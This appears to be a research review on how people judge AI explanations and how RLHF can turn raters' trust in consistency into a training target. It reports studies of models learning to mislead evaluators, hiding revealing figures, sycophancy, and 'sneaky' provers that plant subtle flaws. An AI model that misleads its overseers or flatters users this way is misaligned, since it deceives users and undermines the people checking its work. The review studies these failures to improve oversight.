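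### People using ChatGPT

In June 2024 the team asked 16 people, half of whom knew a lot about language models, to think aloud while answering three questions with ChatGPT's help. One was general, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Another concerned health or the law, and the third was mathematical. Participants could question ChatGPT for as long as they liked, but could not search the web themselves.

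ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with 33 of them. It was wrong in 13, and participants ended up agreeing with nine of those. Their average confidence in those nine was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the right answers they agreed with.

Participants became suspicious when they noticed contradictions. One had to find out whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, so the participant questioned it three more times about individual facts and reached the right answer. Another participant trusted ChatGPT less because it answered simple questions inconsistently.

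Participants then repeated the tasks with a list of suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, but they were more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight. One reason they gave for being more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which was weak evidence unless they had started a new chat.

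The study was too small to show how common these reactions are. People may also check more carefully when they have to think aloud, and these participants opened source links far more often than participants in the later experiment did.

### Answers with and without explanations

Kim and colleagues preregistered the experiment and recruited 308 American adults in August 2024. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two options each, and before answering each one read a response from an AI system called Theta. Theta was fictional, and the researchers had prepared its responses with ChatGPT and a search engine based on a language model. It answered four of each person's questions correctly and four incorrectly. Half of its answers came with an explanation, and half with source links. Participants received no feedback, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that Theta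 could be inaccurate or inconsistent even when it sounded convincing.

The questions came from two children's books of surprising facts. The researchers tested 32 questions on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. One was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The explanation for the wrong answer, "yes", gave Brazil's population as over 213 million and the continent's as around 430 million. Brazil's share is about half, so anyone who divided the two figures could tell that the right answer was "no".

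The table shows how often people agreed with Theta when it gave no source links.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |

People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which intuition misleads. Explanations increased agreement with both. D-prime, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, rose only from −0.33 to −0.17, so people still favoured the wrong answers. They also accepted answers more readily, as the fall in the criterion from −0.61 to −0.86 shows. They rated Theta's justifications almost the same when its answer was right (5.52 out of 7) as when it was wrong (5.51). Explanations also made them much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

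Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil. Another said skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. The third said all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, but also mentioned that echidnas lay eggs. The researchers had not planned these contradictions. ChatGPT produced them when asked to defend wrong answers. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contradicted itself.

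People agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent, and 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions therefore raised people's accuracy from 16.7% to 30.3%, but people still accepted the wrong answer in most cases.

### How much the contradictions should have mattered

Of the 24 explanations, 12 were right and consistent, nine were wrong and consistent, and three were wrong and contradictory. So 12 of the 21 consistent explanations (57%) were right, and none of the contradictory ones were. The table compares these figures with how often people accepted Theta's answers, whether or not there were source links.

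| | Theta was right | People agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 72% |
| Consistent explanation | 57% | 81% |
| Contradictory explanation | 0% | 70% |

Overall, people gave consistency too little weight. Accuracy was 57 percentage points higher for consistent explanations than for contradictory ones, but agreement was only 11 points higher.

However, people gave too much weight to consistency and far too little to contradictions. A consistent explanation raised the chance that Theta was right by seven points, and people agreed nine points more often than when there was no explanation. A contradictory explanation lowered the chance by 50 points, but people agreed only two points less often.

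The evidence that people gave too little weight to contradictions is stronger than the evidence that they trusted consistent explanations too much. Someone who thinks answers with consistent explanations are only 57% likely to be right may still sensibly accept them all, so the rate at which people agreed doesn't show how confident they were. The facts and figures in the explanations may also have persuaded people more than the absence of a contradiction did. And nobody told the participants that Theta was wrong half the time. If they assumed that it was right 90% of the time, a consistent explanation should have raised their estimate to 92%, so accepting 81% of such answers would not have been too trusting.

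These excuses are weaker for the contradictory explanations, because everyone could compare the figures on Brazil. The participants would have done better by paying more attention to consistency. Accepting every consistent explanation and rejecting every contradictory one would have given the right answer to 15 of the 24, or 63%. When they saw an explanation, the participants were right about half the time, no more often than if they had always agreed with Theta.

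Only three explanations contradicted themselves, though, so the result may depend on those particular questions. Kim and colleagues did not choose at random which explanations would contain contradictions. ChatGPT may have contradicted itself on questions where the wrong answer was especially hard to defend, and people may have doubted those answers anyway. For example, some participants probably knew that echidnas lay eggs. The sample is also little evidence of how often contradictions accompany a model's natural errors, because the researchers gave ChatGPT the answers to defend.

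### Contradictions assigned at random

A later experiment removed the main weakness by varying consistency and correctness separately. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, gave the same 12 questions to 604 American adults who did not use chatbots often. Every question had four possible explanations, and each participant saw two of each type across eight questions. The four versions for Brazil were:

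- Right and consistent: no, because Brazil has 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or 48%.
- Right and contradictory: no, but more than two thirds of the continent's people do live there.
- Wrong and consistent: yes, because Brazil has over 210 million people and its neighbours have far fewer.
- Wrong and contradictory: yes, because Brazil has over 213 million of about 430 million people.

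The consistent explanation for the wrong answer left out the continent's total population, which would have exposed the error. Leaving out evidence can thus make a false answer more consistent. Some contradictions also help a reader more than others. A reader can get the right answer from the population figures in the fourth version, but can only tell from the second version that something is wrong.

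To produce most of the contradictory explanations, the researchers asked the model GPT-4o to put a contradiction in the middle of the paragraph, where a careful reader would probably catch it and a skimmer would miss it. Participants clearly reacted to these contradictions:

| | Consistent | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta | 85% | 62% |
| Gave the right answer | 45% | 45% |
| Rating of Theta's justification, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
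| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 22% | 43% |
| Time spent on the question | 57 seconds | 77 seconds |

Distrusting contradictory explanations did not make people more accurate, because explanations for right and wrong answers contradicted themselves equally often. People who rejected more of the wrong answers also rejected more of the right ones. People overweighted consistency in this experiment, since it changed their agreement by 23 points but did not indicate whether an answer was right.

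This mistake was reasonable, however, because participants had no way to discover that contradictions didn't indicate whether an answer was right, and outside the experiment a contradiction is usually some sign of error. In the earlier sample, only explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and Chen and colleagues had to instruct GPT-4o to contradict itself in explanations for right ones.

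The two experiments suggest that people use a rule of thumb of distrusting contradictions and do not adjust it to the model they are checking. Consistency was a much weaker sign of a correct answer in the second experiment than in the first, but it had a larger effect on whether people agreed with the model. People could hardly have adjusted without learning which answers were right. In another set of experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time when they received no feedback.

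The 23-point effect may not be due to consistency alone. For some questions, the researchers told GPT-4o to begin the contradicting sentence with words such as "However it might be". Other contradictory explanations said that claims were "supposedly" true. Such wording made the explanations sound less certain, and Steyvers and colleagues had found that uncertain wording strongly reduces trust. A cleaner test would use equally confident wording in every version. Contradictions were also unusually common, appearing in half of Theta's explanations, which may have made participants more suspicious.

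### Describing the AI as a machine or a companion

Before the questions, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to watch one of three short videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as companions. In both an earlier experiment with 470 people and this second one, the companion video led viewers to credit language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

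The videos did not significantly change how often people agreed with Theta overall, which ranged from 74% to 77% across the four groups. But the machine video made people respond more strongly to contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 87.26% of the consistent answers and 57.05% of the contradictory ones, a gap of 30 points, compared with 23 for all participants.

Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine may help people stay vigilant. The machine video made viewers rely more on consistency when judging answers. These viewers don't seem to have become more sceptical in general, because they accepted consistent answers at least as readily as other people did. The result also isn't evidence that they became more sensitive to the truth, since contradictions were unrelated to the truth in this experiment. Relying more on consistency would help an overseer whose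 model mostly contradicts itself when it is wrong, but it wouldn't protect against errors that the model explains consistently.

Believing that language models have cognitive capacities, such as reasoning or knowing things, may still affect trust. Participants who attributed more of these capacities to language models agreed with Theta somewhat more often. But this is only a correlation, and the companion video did not increase agreement even though it made people attribute more of these capacities to the models.

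### When separate answers disagree

The contradictions so far have been within a single response, but overseers can also compare several answers to the same question. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) first looked at how 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers differed. Sometimes the main answers conflicted, but often one answer only added details or paraphrased the other.

Next, 252 people read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The correct passages named the United Kingdom and the incorrect ones named Germany. Readers whose passages disagreed thought the AI was less capable but scored higher on questions about what they had read. The effects were clearest for people who read two passages, and a third passage seemed to bring no further benefit.

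Disagreement may therefore have made people read more carefully. But people can understand both passages and still choose the wrong answer, because seeing one passage for Germany and one for the United Kingdom does not show which is correct. The experiment also used only one question, so its results may not hold for others.

People don't always treat disagreement as a warning. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 people at a university ten GPT-4 answers to the same question. They found no significant effect on trust in the questionnaires, but in interviews participants interpreted the answers differently. One thought the system was reliable because the answers were similar. Another said that frequent disagreement would reduce their trust, yet also took the variety of facts as a sign that the system was knowledgeable,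 "whether some of the facts are true or not".

One of the questions shows why agreement can mislead. The puzzle was to work out which of three women has an elder brother, and it stated that one of them, Keira, was the oldest in her family. Eight of the ten answers still began by naming Keira, though some went on to say that her brother must be younger. A reader who compared only the opening lines would have seen strong agreement, but could have found the mistake by reading a single answer closely.

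### Missed contradictions

An overseer may accept a contradictory answer because she doesn't notice the contradiction or because she notices it and trusts the answer anyway. Neither Kim nor Chen asked people directly what they had noticed, but their results allow a rough estimate. Suppose that everyone who noticed a contradiction rejected the answer, and that everyone who missed it agreed as often as people who saw a consistent explanation. The observed rates of agreement would then imply that about 16% of Kim's readers and 27% of Chen's noticed. The true figures would be higher if some people noticed a contradiction but accepted the answer.

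Chen's participants probably noticed the contradictions more often than that, since they spent 20 seconds longer on contradictory explanations. Some may have decided that one odd sentence did not outweigh the rest of the paragraph. Others may have seen the conflict but not known which side was right, and so accepted Theta's stated answer.

An older experiment shows how useful contradictions can be to people who notice them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to fool readers. Each group had 16 people, who each judged 20 claims. One group saw explanations by GPT-3.5, a model now long outdated, while another had no help.

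| | With an explanation | Without help |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the model judged correctly | 87% | 61% |
| Claims the model judged wrongly | 35% | 49% |

Correct explanations helped people judge the claims, while wrong ones made their judgments worse. When people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, their most common reason was that it contradicted itself (40.7% of these cases). For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled the claim false, but its explanation gave the same places of death and burial. A participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim and gave the right answer.

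The 40.7% covers only the wrong explanations that people rejected, so it does not show how often people caught contradictions. People rejected only 35% of the wrong explanations, which means they caught about 14% of all the wrong ones by noticing a contradiction. If newer models contradict themselves less often when they are wrong, readers will lose the cue that helped them most here.

Participants who accepted wrong explanations did not necessarily show poor judgement. The model judged 78% of the claims correctly, so someone who always agreed with it would have done slightly better than the participants, who were right 74% of the time. Many participants said they knew nothing about the subject and just trusted ChatGPT, so they were deferring to the model rather than relying on consistency.

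Theta's users seem to have reacted less strongly to contradictions than Berman's mock jurors, although verdicts and agreement with an AI are not directly comparable. One likely reason is that no lawyer pointed out the contradictions to the users. The explanations were at most 180 words long and required no special knowledge. Contradictions several pages apart in a technical report would be harder to spot.

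All the participants in these experiments were crowdworkers, students or other volunteers. We found no comparable experiment with professional raters, so we don't know how strongly contradictions affect the people whose judgements train AI models. Raters may learn to look for contradictions, but some work under time pressure on unfamiliar subjects. Experience also doesn't guarantee that they weigh contradictions correctly, as the Dutch detectives showed.

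## What happens when a model is trained on these judgements?

The people who judged Theta's answers accepted fewer of them when the explanation contradicted itself. If raters react the same way and a developer trains a model on their ratings, the model will learn to avoid contradictions. It can do so by correcting the answer or by dropping the figure that exposed the error, as in the consistent explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil, and a rater who notices only contradictions rewards both equally.

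### How a rater's bias becomes a target

The reward model in RLHF learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers. It scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters prefer A three times out of four, A's score is about 1.1 higher. The developer then trains the language model to score highly, with a penalty for straying far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the ideal result of this last step:

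new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

Suppose raters can spot contradictions but can't tell whether an answer is right. They prefer any consistent answer to a contradictory one three times out of four, and have no preference between two consistent ones. The table shows what happens on a hard question if β is 2, so that training makes each consistent answer nine times as likely, relative to the contradictory one, as it was before.

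| Answer | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and contradictory | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong, with the revealing figure left out | 1.1 | 40% | 72% |
| Right and consistent | 1.1 | 10% | 18% |

The model is right more often after training, so the raters' bias has helped somewhat. But an overseer who accepts every consistent answer would now accept 72 wrong answers out of every 100 answers, up from 40. Contradictions made it possible to detect 50 of the 90 wrong answers before training, but only 10 of 82 afterwards. The likelihood ratio for consistency falls from 2.25 to 1.14.

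Training raises the probability of both consistent answers by the same factor, so their ratio stays at four to one. If the model had usually been right before training, the same raters would mostly have rewarded right answers. The danger is therefore greatest on questions the model usually gets wrong.

The example may exaggerate how strongly raters penalize contradictions. Hosking and colleagues found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to inconsistency and factual errors. If so, training would remove fewer contradictions, leaving more to serve as warnings.

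### Evidence from flattery

Researchers have studied this loop more closely for another bias, sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sharma and colleagues (cited in Shapira and colleagues) found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models learn this preference, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several new answers made the model more sycophantic, and picking from more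 answers increased the effect. On the other prompts, the same method made the model less sycophantic.

These reward models favoured correction most of the time, but a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the version before it. This is consistent with the theory, because when β is large, a few agreeable answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeable answers score lower on average.

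The problem has also appeared in a commercial product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception in the prompt.

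They also propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, which requires a reliable detector of agreement. A similar penalty for hiding contradictions would be harder to apply, because the detector would have to identify which figure the model had left out.

### The 2024 experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a widely cited experiment on whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. It used two seven-billion-parameter models, which are tiny by current standards. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

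Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid more for correct judgements.

For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem instead of using a reward model. They chose those tests to imitate the simple ones that people write.

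| | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. Evaluators didn't make less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

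Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One began by defending option A and ended up defending option B. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The model also invented more convincing evidence, quoted the passage selectively and made subtle errors about cause and effect. Its wrong programs became harder to read, contained fewer of the obvious bugs that evaluators looked for first, and passed the evaluators' own tests. This evidence fits the worry that evaluators mistake consistency for truth well, but it comes from reading examples, so it doesn't show how much of the increase in accepted errors came from fewer contradictions.

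### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious flaws in the question-answering experiment. Neither reward model saw the passage, so neither could check an argument against it. The model in training saw only the opening of each passage. According to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of these openings didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could learn to sound right but usually couldn't work out the answer. When they reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

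They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages again, accuracy was little better than guessing, so most of the improvement depended on the text that had been cut.

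*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team that busy people can't check long articles either, and that cutting off text is common in training. The first point is a fair defence of using a reward model that can't see the passage, although the team's paper had not mentioned this choice. It doesn't explain why the model being trained shouldn't see the passage either. The experiment is better evidence about what happens when a model can't find the right answer than about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

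Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. Their model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody measured whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback, but they doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on hired raters' judgements.

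### Rewarding solutions that are easy to check

Developers can also include ease of checking in the reward. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained an OpenAI model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original model's solutions.

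The researchers then trained two models in alternating rounds. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A much larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with right solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. Each new verifier trained partly on earlier provers' solutions, including the wrong ones that had fooled earlier verifiers.

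By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and far more of the helpful solutions were right. The model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions came to look sound apart from one small flaw, such as translating a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. Contractors became worse at catching these solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

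Ordinary preference training gives a convincing wrong answer a high score. Prover-verifier training penalizes a model in the helpful role for a wrong solution that the verifier rates above average, and the penalty grows as the solution becomes more convincing. This discourages the model from making wrong solutions look good, so a clear and consistent solution should be better evidence that the answer is right.

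The developer can impose that penalty only if they know which solutions are wrong, and Kirchner and colleagues had the correct answers. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people's ability to judge its solutions didn't change significantly, again in a pilot study. The method also worked poorly when the verifier was extremely small or as large as the prover. It is uncertain whether the method would work in subjects without known answers.

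### Coherence as a training signal

Another approach does without both raters and known answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which trains a model on labels that it generates itself. Given a set of claims, a search program looks for the true-or-false labels with the highest value of

α × predictability − contradictions

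Predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives each label after seeing all the others, and α sets its weight. A contradiction is a pair of labels that breaks a simple rule, such as that two different answers to one problem can't both be correct. The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions.

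A model trained on these labels was 91% accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 92% for one trained on the correct labels. At judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, it scored 68%, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on crowdworkers' labels. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet this way. On average it matched one trained on high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

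ICM's labels have to fit what the model learned in its original training as well as be consistent with each other, and consistency alone doesn't explain the method's success. In one task, people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, while ICM reached 80%. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes the related theoretical argument that such methods succeed when the original model already approximates well the process that produced the data. If the model has learned a misconception, the most coherent set of labels may contain it.

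The most coherent labels may also reflect something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems with two solutions and added a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most of the methods tested lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. On political statements, nearly all followed the statement's political leaning more closely than its factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM, but they tested a method that needs less computation and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

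Coherence training can make a model more accurate while making consistency a worse cue to truth. The search for consistent labels removes contradictions from false labels as well as true ones, so a developer who finds no contradictions afterwards has learned almost nothing about whether the labels are right. Errors could easily go unnoticed, because developers most need these methods when nobody knows the right answers.

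### When other signals replace raters' impressions

In much of mathematics and programming, developers can use an automatic check, rather than impressions, to decide which answers to reward. If the check is sound, a wrong answer gets no reward, even if it is consistent. But Wen and colleagues (2025) note that such rewards are unavailable for most tasks.

The check also has to be thorough. In the 2024 experiment, the programming reward was automatic, but it relied on two easy tests that many wrong programs could pass. Checking only the final answer also leaves the explanation untested, which is how Kirchner's model became accurate but unintelligible. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on true correctness misled evaluators far less often when their answers were wrong. This is compatible with Kirchner's result, because a reward for correctness gives a model no incentive to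 persuade people or to be clear.

Expert rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain, can extend this approach to some questions in medicine or law. A rubric that required South America's total population would have penalised the explanation that left it out. Rubrics work when experts know the answer and can foresee which omissions matter, so they work less well for original research, strategic advice or long reports on unfamiliar subjects. Someone also still has to judge whether the answer meets each requirement.

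If an AI does that judging, it may bring raters' biases back. In the helpfulness comparisons, a model trained on GPT-4o's labels was 65.2% accurate, almost the same as one trained on crowdworkers' labels. The 2025 paper suggests that the human data used to train GPT-4o may limit its judgement.

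## Can training make raters better judges, or only more suspicious?

Developers could try to keep raters' mistakes from shaping a model by teaching raters what to look for. Courts have tried something similar with jurors, and psychologists have tested whether the jurors improved. A lesson meant to help people tell good evidence from bad can make them less willing to believe any of it. Most of the lessons for jurors cover how witnesses identify suspects rather than how to treat contradictions, but lessons for raters could fail in the same way.

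### Warnings to jurors

Since the 1970s, many American judges have read jurors the *Telfaire* instruction, which tells them to consider whether a witness had a good opportunity to see the offender, along with more general matters such as whether her identifications were consistent. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) describes tests of this instruction. In an experiment by Greene, it cut convictions from 41% to 7% when the identification was strong. When the identification was weak, 3% of jurors convicted with or without the instruction. Jurors who heard the instruction treated strong and weak identifications almost alike. Another team found that it made jurors neither more sceptical nor more sensitive to the strength of the identification.

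In 2012 New Jersey introduced much more detailed jury instructions on eyewitness identification, often called the Henderson instructions after the court case that led to them. The judge tells jurors that memory does not work like a video recording, that stress and poor lighting can cause mistakes, and that a confident witness may be wrong. The judge also warns that a police officer who knows which person is the suspect may influence the witness's choice.

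Papailiou and colleagues showed 335 adults a video of a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness, who had picked the defendant from a set of photographs. In the weak version, the officer knew which photograph showed the suspect, asked leading questions and told the witness afterwards that she had chosen correctly. In the strong version, the police avoided these mistakes. The judge read either the New Jersey instruction or a short standard one from Florida.

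Two other experiments tested lessons that gave people more explanation. Pawlenko and colleagues (2013), as described by Papailiou and colleagues, showed students 24 slides about what makes identifications reliable, known as the I-I-Eye aid, before they read about a murder trial. Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, gave British adults a "training direction" that explained how false memories form, with examples from research, before they read about a killing. The table treats a conviction on strong evidence as a hit and a conviction on weak evidence as a false alarm. D-prime therefore measures how well verdicts distinguished strong from weak evidence, and a higher c means more reluctance to convict.

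| | Convicted, strong evidence | Convicted, weak evidence | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida instruction | 26% | 23% | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| New Jersey instruction | 12% | 9% | 0.17 | 1.26 |
| Standard instructions, Pawlenko | about 30% | about 30% | about 0 | about 0.5 |
| I-I-Eye slides, Pawlenko | 55% | 16% | 1.12 | 0.43 |
| No direction, Helm | 72.1% | 41.2% | 0.81 | −0.18 |
| Training direction, Helm | 73.3% | 23.5% | 1.34 | 0.05 |

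The New Jersey instruction halved convictions but hardly changed how well verdicts followed the quality of the evidence. Each group had only 80 to 88 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. The slides, by contrast, made students more likely to convict on strong evidence and less likely on weak evidence.

As in Berman's mock trials, verdicts are only a rough measure of whether jurors believed the witness, but jurors who heard the New Jersey instruction said the strong and weak witnesses had influenced their verdicts about equally (4.12 and 4.15 out of 6). They were no less confident in their verdicts than other jurors, and nearly all said they had understood the judge. Similarly, a rater's feeling that she has understood her training is poor evidence that the training worked.

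### Why some lessons worked better

Later experiments mostly confirm that the original New Jersey instruction does not make jurors more discerning. Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Henderson Instructions*, found that it made 468 mock jurors more sceptical of identifications in general but did not affect their verdicts. Jones, Bergold and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony*, tested several versions on 452 people, and none changed verdicts. Expert testimony reduced convictions, but it did so whether the identification was good or bad.

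The instruction did not change verdicts even when jurors discussed the case. In *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom*, Bergold, Jones and colleagues (2021) had 79 juries of five to nine people watch a trial and deliberate. The juries convicted more often when the police had followed good procedures, but they also tended to convict more often when the witness had seen the crime under worse conditions, for instance when the attacker had a weapon, which can draw attention away from a face.

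Papailiou and colleagues suggest several reasons why jurors discounted strong testimony as well as weak. The instruction told them that high stress can impair memory, for example, but not how much stress counts as high. The judge also took about 15 minutes to read it, compared with five for the standard instruction, and jurors may have wondered why the judge would spend so long on the failings of eyewitnesses unless this one was unreliable. The students who saw the slides had less reason to draw that conclusion, because the lesson came before the case and apparently from the researchers. A developer who lectures raters on AI errors could unintentionally lead them to conclude that the answers they are judging are unreliable.

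Helm's results suggest that explanation and examples help. A brief warning from the judge did not significantly change verdicts, while the longer lesson reduced convictions only in the weak case, where eight memory experts had all said they would acquit. One witness in that case named the defendant only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from the first. The lesson had described this kind of error, in which a witness mistakes a familiar person for the offender. After the lesson, 71% of people knew that such errors happen, compared with 49% of those who received no direction.

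But Helm's test of whether the lesson affected the weak case more than the strong one narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.096). As in Pawlenko's experiment, people also read a short summary instead of watching a trial, so flaws in the evidence may have been easier to spot. Still, rewriting a poor lesson can sometimes improve it. *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification* (Jones and Penrod, 2018) tested a rewritten version of the New Jersey instruction and found that it made readers of a trial transcript more sensitive to how well the witness could have seen the crime. The original had no effect in the same experiment.

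### Training people to detect lies

Lie detection is closer to a rater's work because the trainee judges many statements instead of reaching one verdict. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 experiments comparing trained people with untrained ones. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 experiments that reported lies and truths separately, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and on truths by only 0.06.

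Trained people caught more lies without becoming less accurate on truths, so they became somewhat better judges as well as more suspicious. If training had only made them more suspicious, they would also have disbelieved more honest people. In earlier research, people recognised on average 47% of lies and 61% of truths. If training raised the first figure to 55% and left the second unchanged, d-prime would double from 0.20 to 0.40, while c, counting belief in a true statement as a hit, would move from −0.18 to −0.08. People would still be poor at detecting lies.

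Training people to judge the content of what someone says worked better than training them to judge voice or body language. This is encouraging for raters, who usually have only text. Training that taught signs of honesty instead of signs of lying improved accuracy only on truthful statements. Raters who learn only about errors might get better at finding faults but no better at recognising sound answers.

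### What people learn from feedback

Feedback on the correct answers had only small effects in lie-detection training, but it had a far larger effect on how much people trusted AI assistants in four experiments by Cameron Jones and colleagues (2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, always wrong or right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

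The third experiment gives the clearest comparison because the researchers chose at random which participants would learn the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth question, they used one that the participant had answered correctly and was almost certain about. The assistant argued for the wrong answer, and the table shows how often it persuaded people to give up the right one.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
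|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people gave up their own right answer about equally often with either assistant (38% and 48%, not a significant difference). With feedback, people learned to distrust an assistant that had been wrong, but those whose assistant had been right gave up their own right answer in two-thirds of cases, far more often than people without feedback. Averaged across the two assistants, the rate was about the same with feedback (44%) as without it (43%), so feedback taught people which assistant to trust but not how to recognise a false argument.

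People who received one-line hints from the assistant, rather than a conversation, showed a similar pattern. With feedback, they followed the final hint, which was wrong, 25% of the time if the earlier hints had been right and 6% of the time if the earlier hints had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People could therefore learn how reliable the assistant was without a conversation, as long as they knew when it had been wrong.

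Even with feedback, an assistant that had been wrong before often persuaded people who were unsure of their own answers. In the first experiment, participants had little idea about the fifth question, and an assistant that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of them, compared with 95% for one that had been right four times. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. Raters often judge subjects they know little about, so these two experiments may be closer to their situation than the third.

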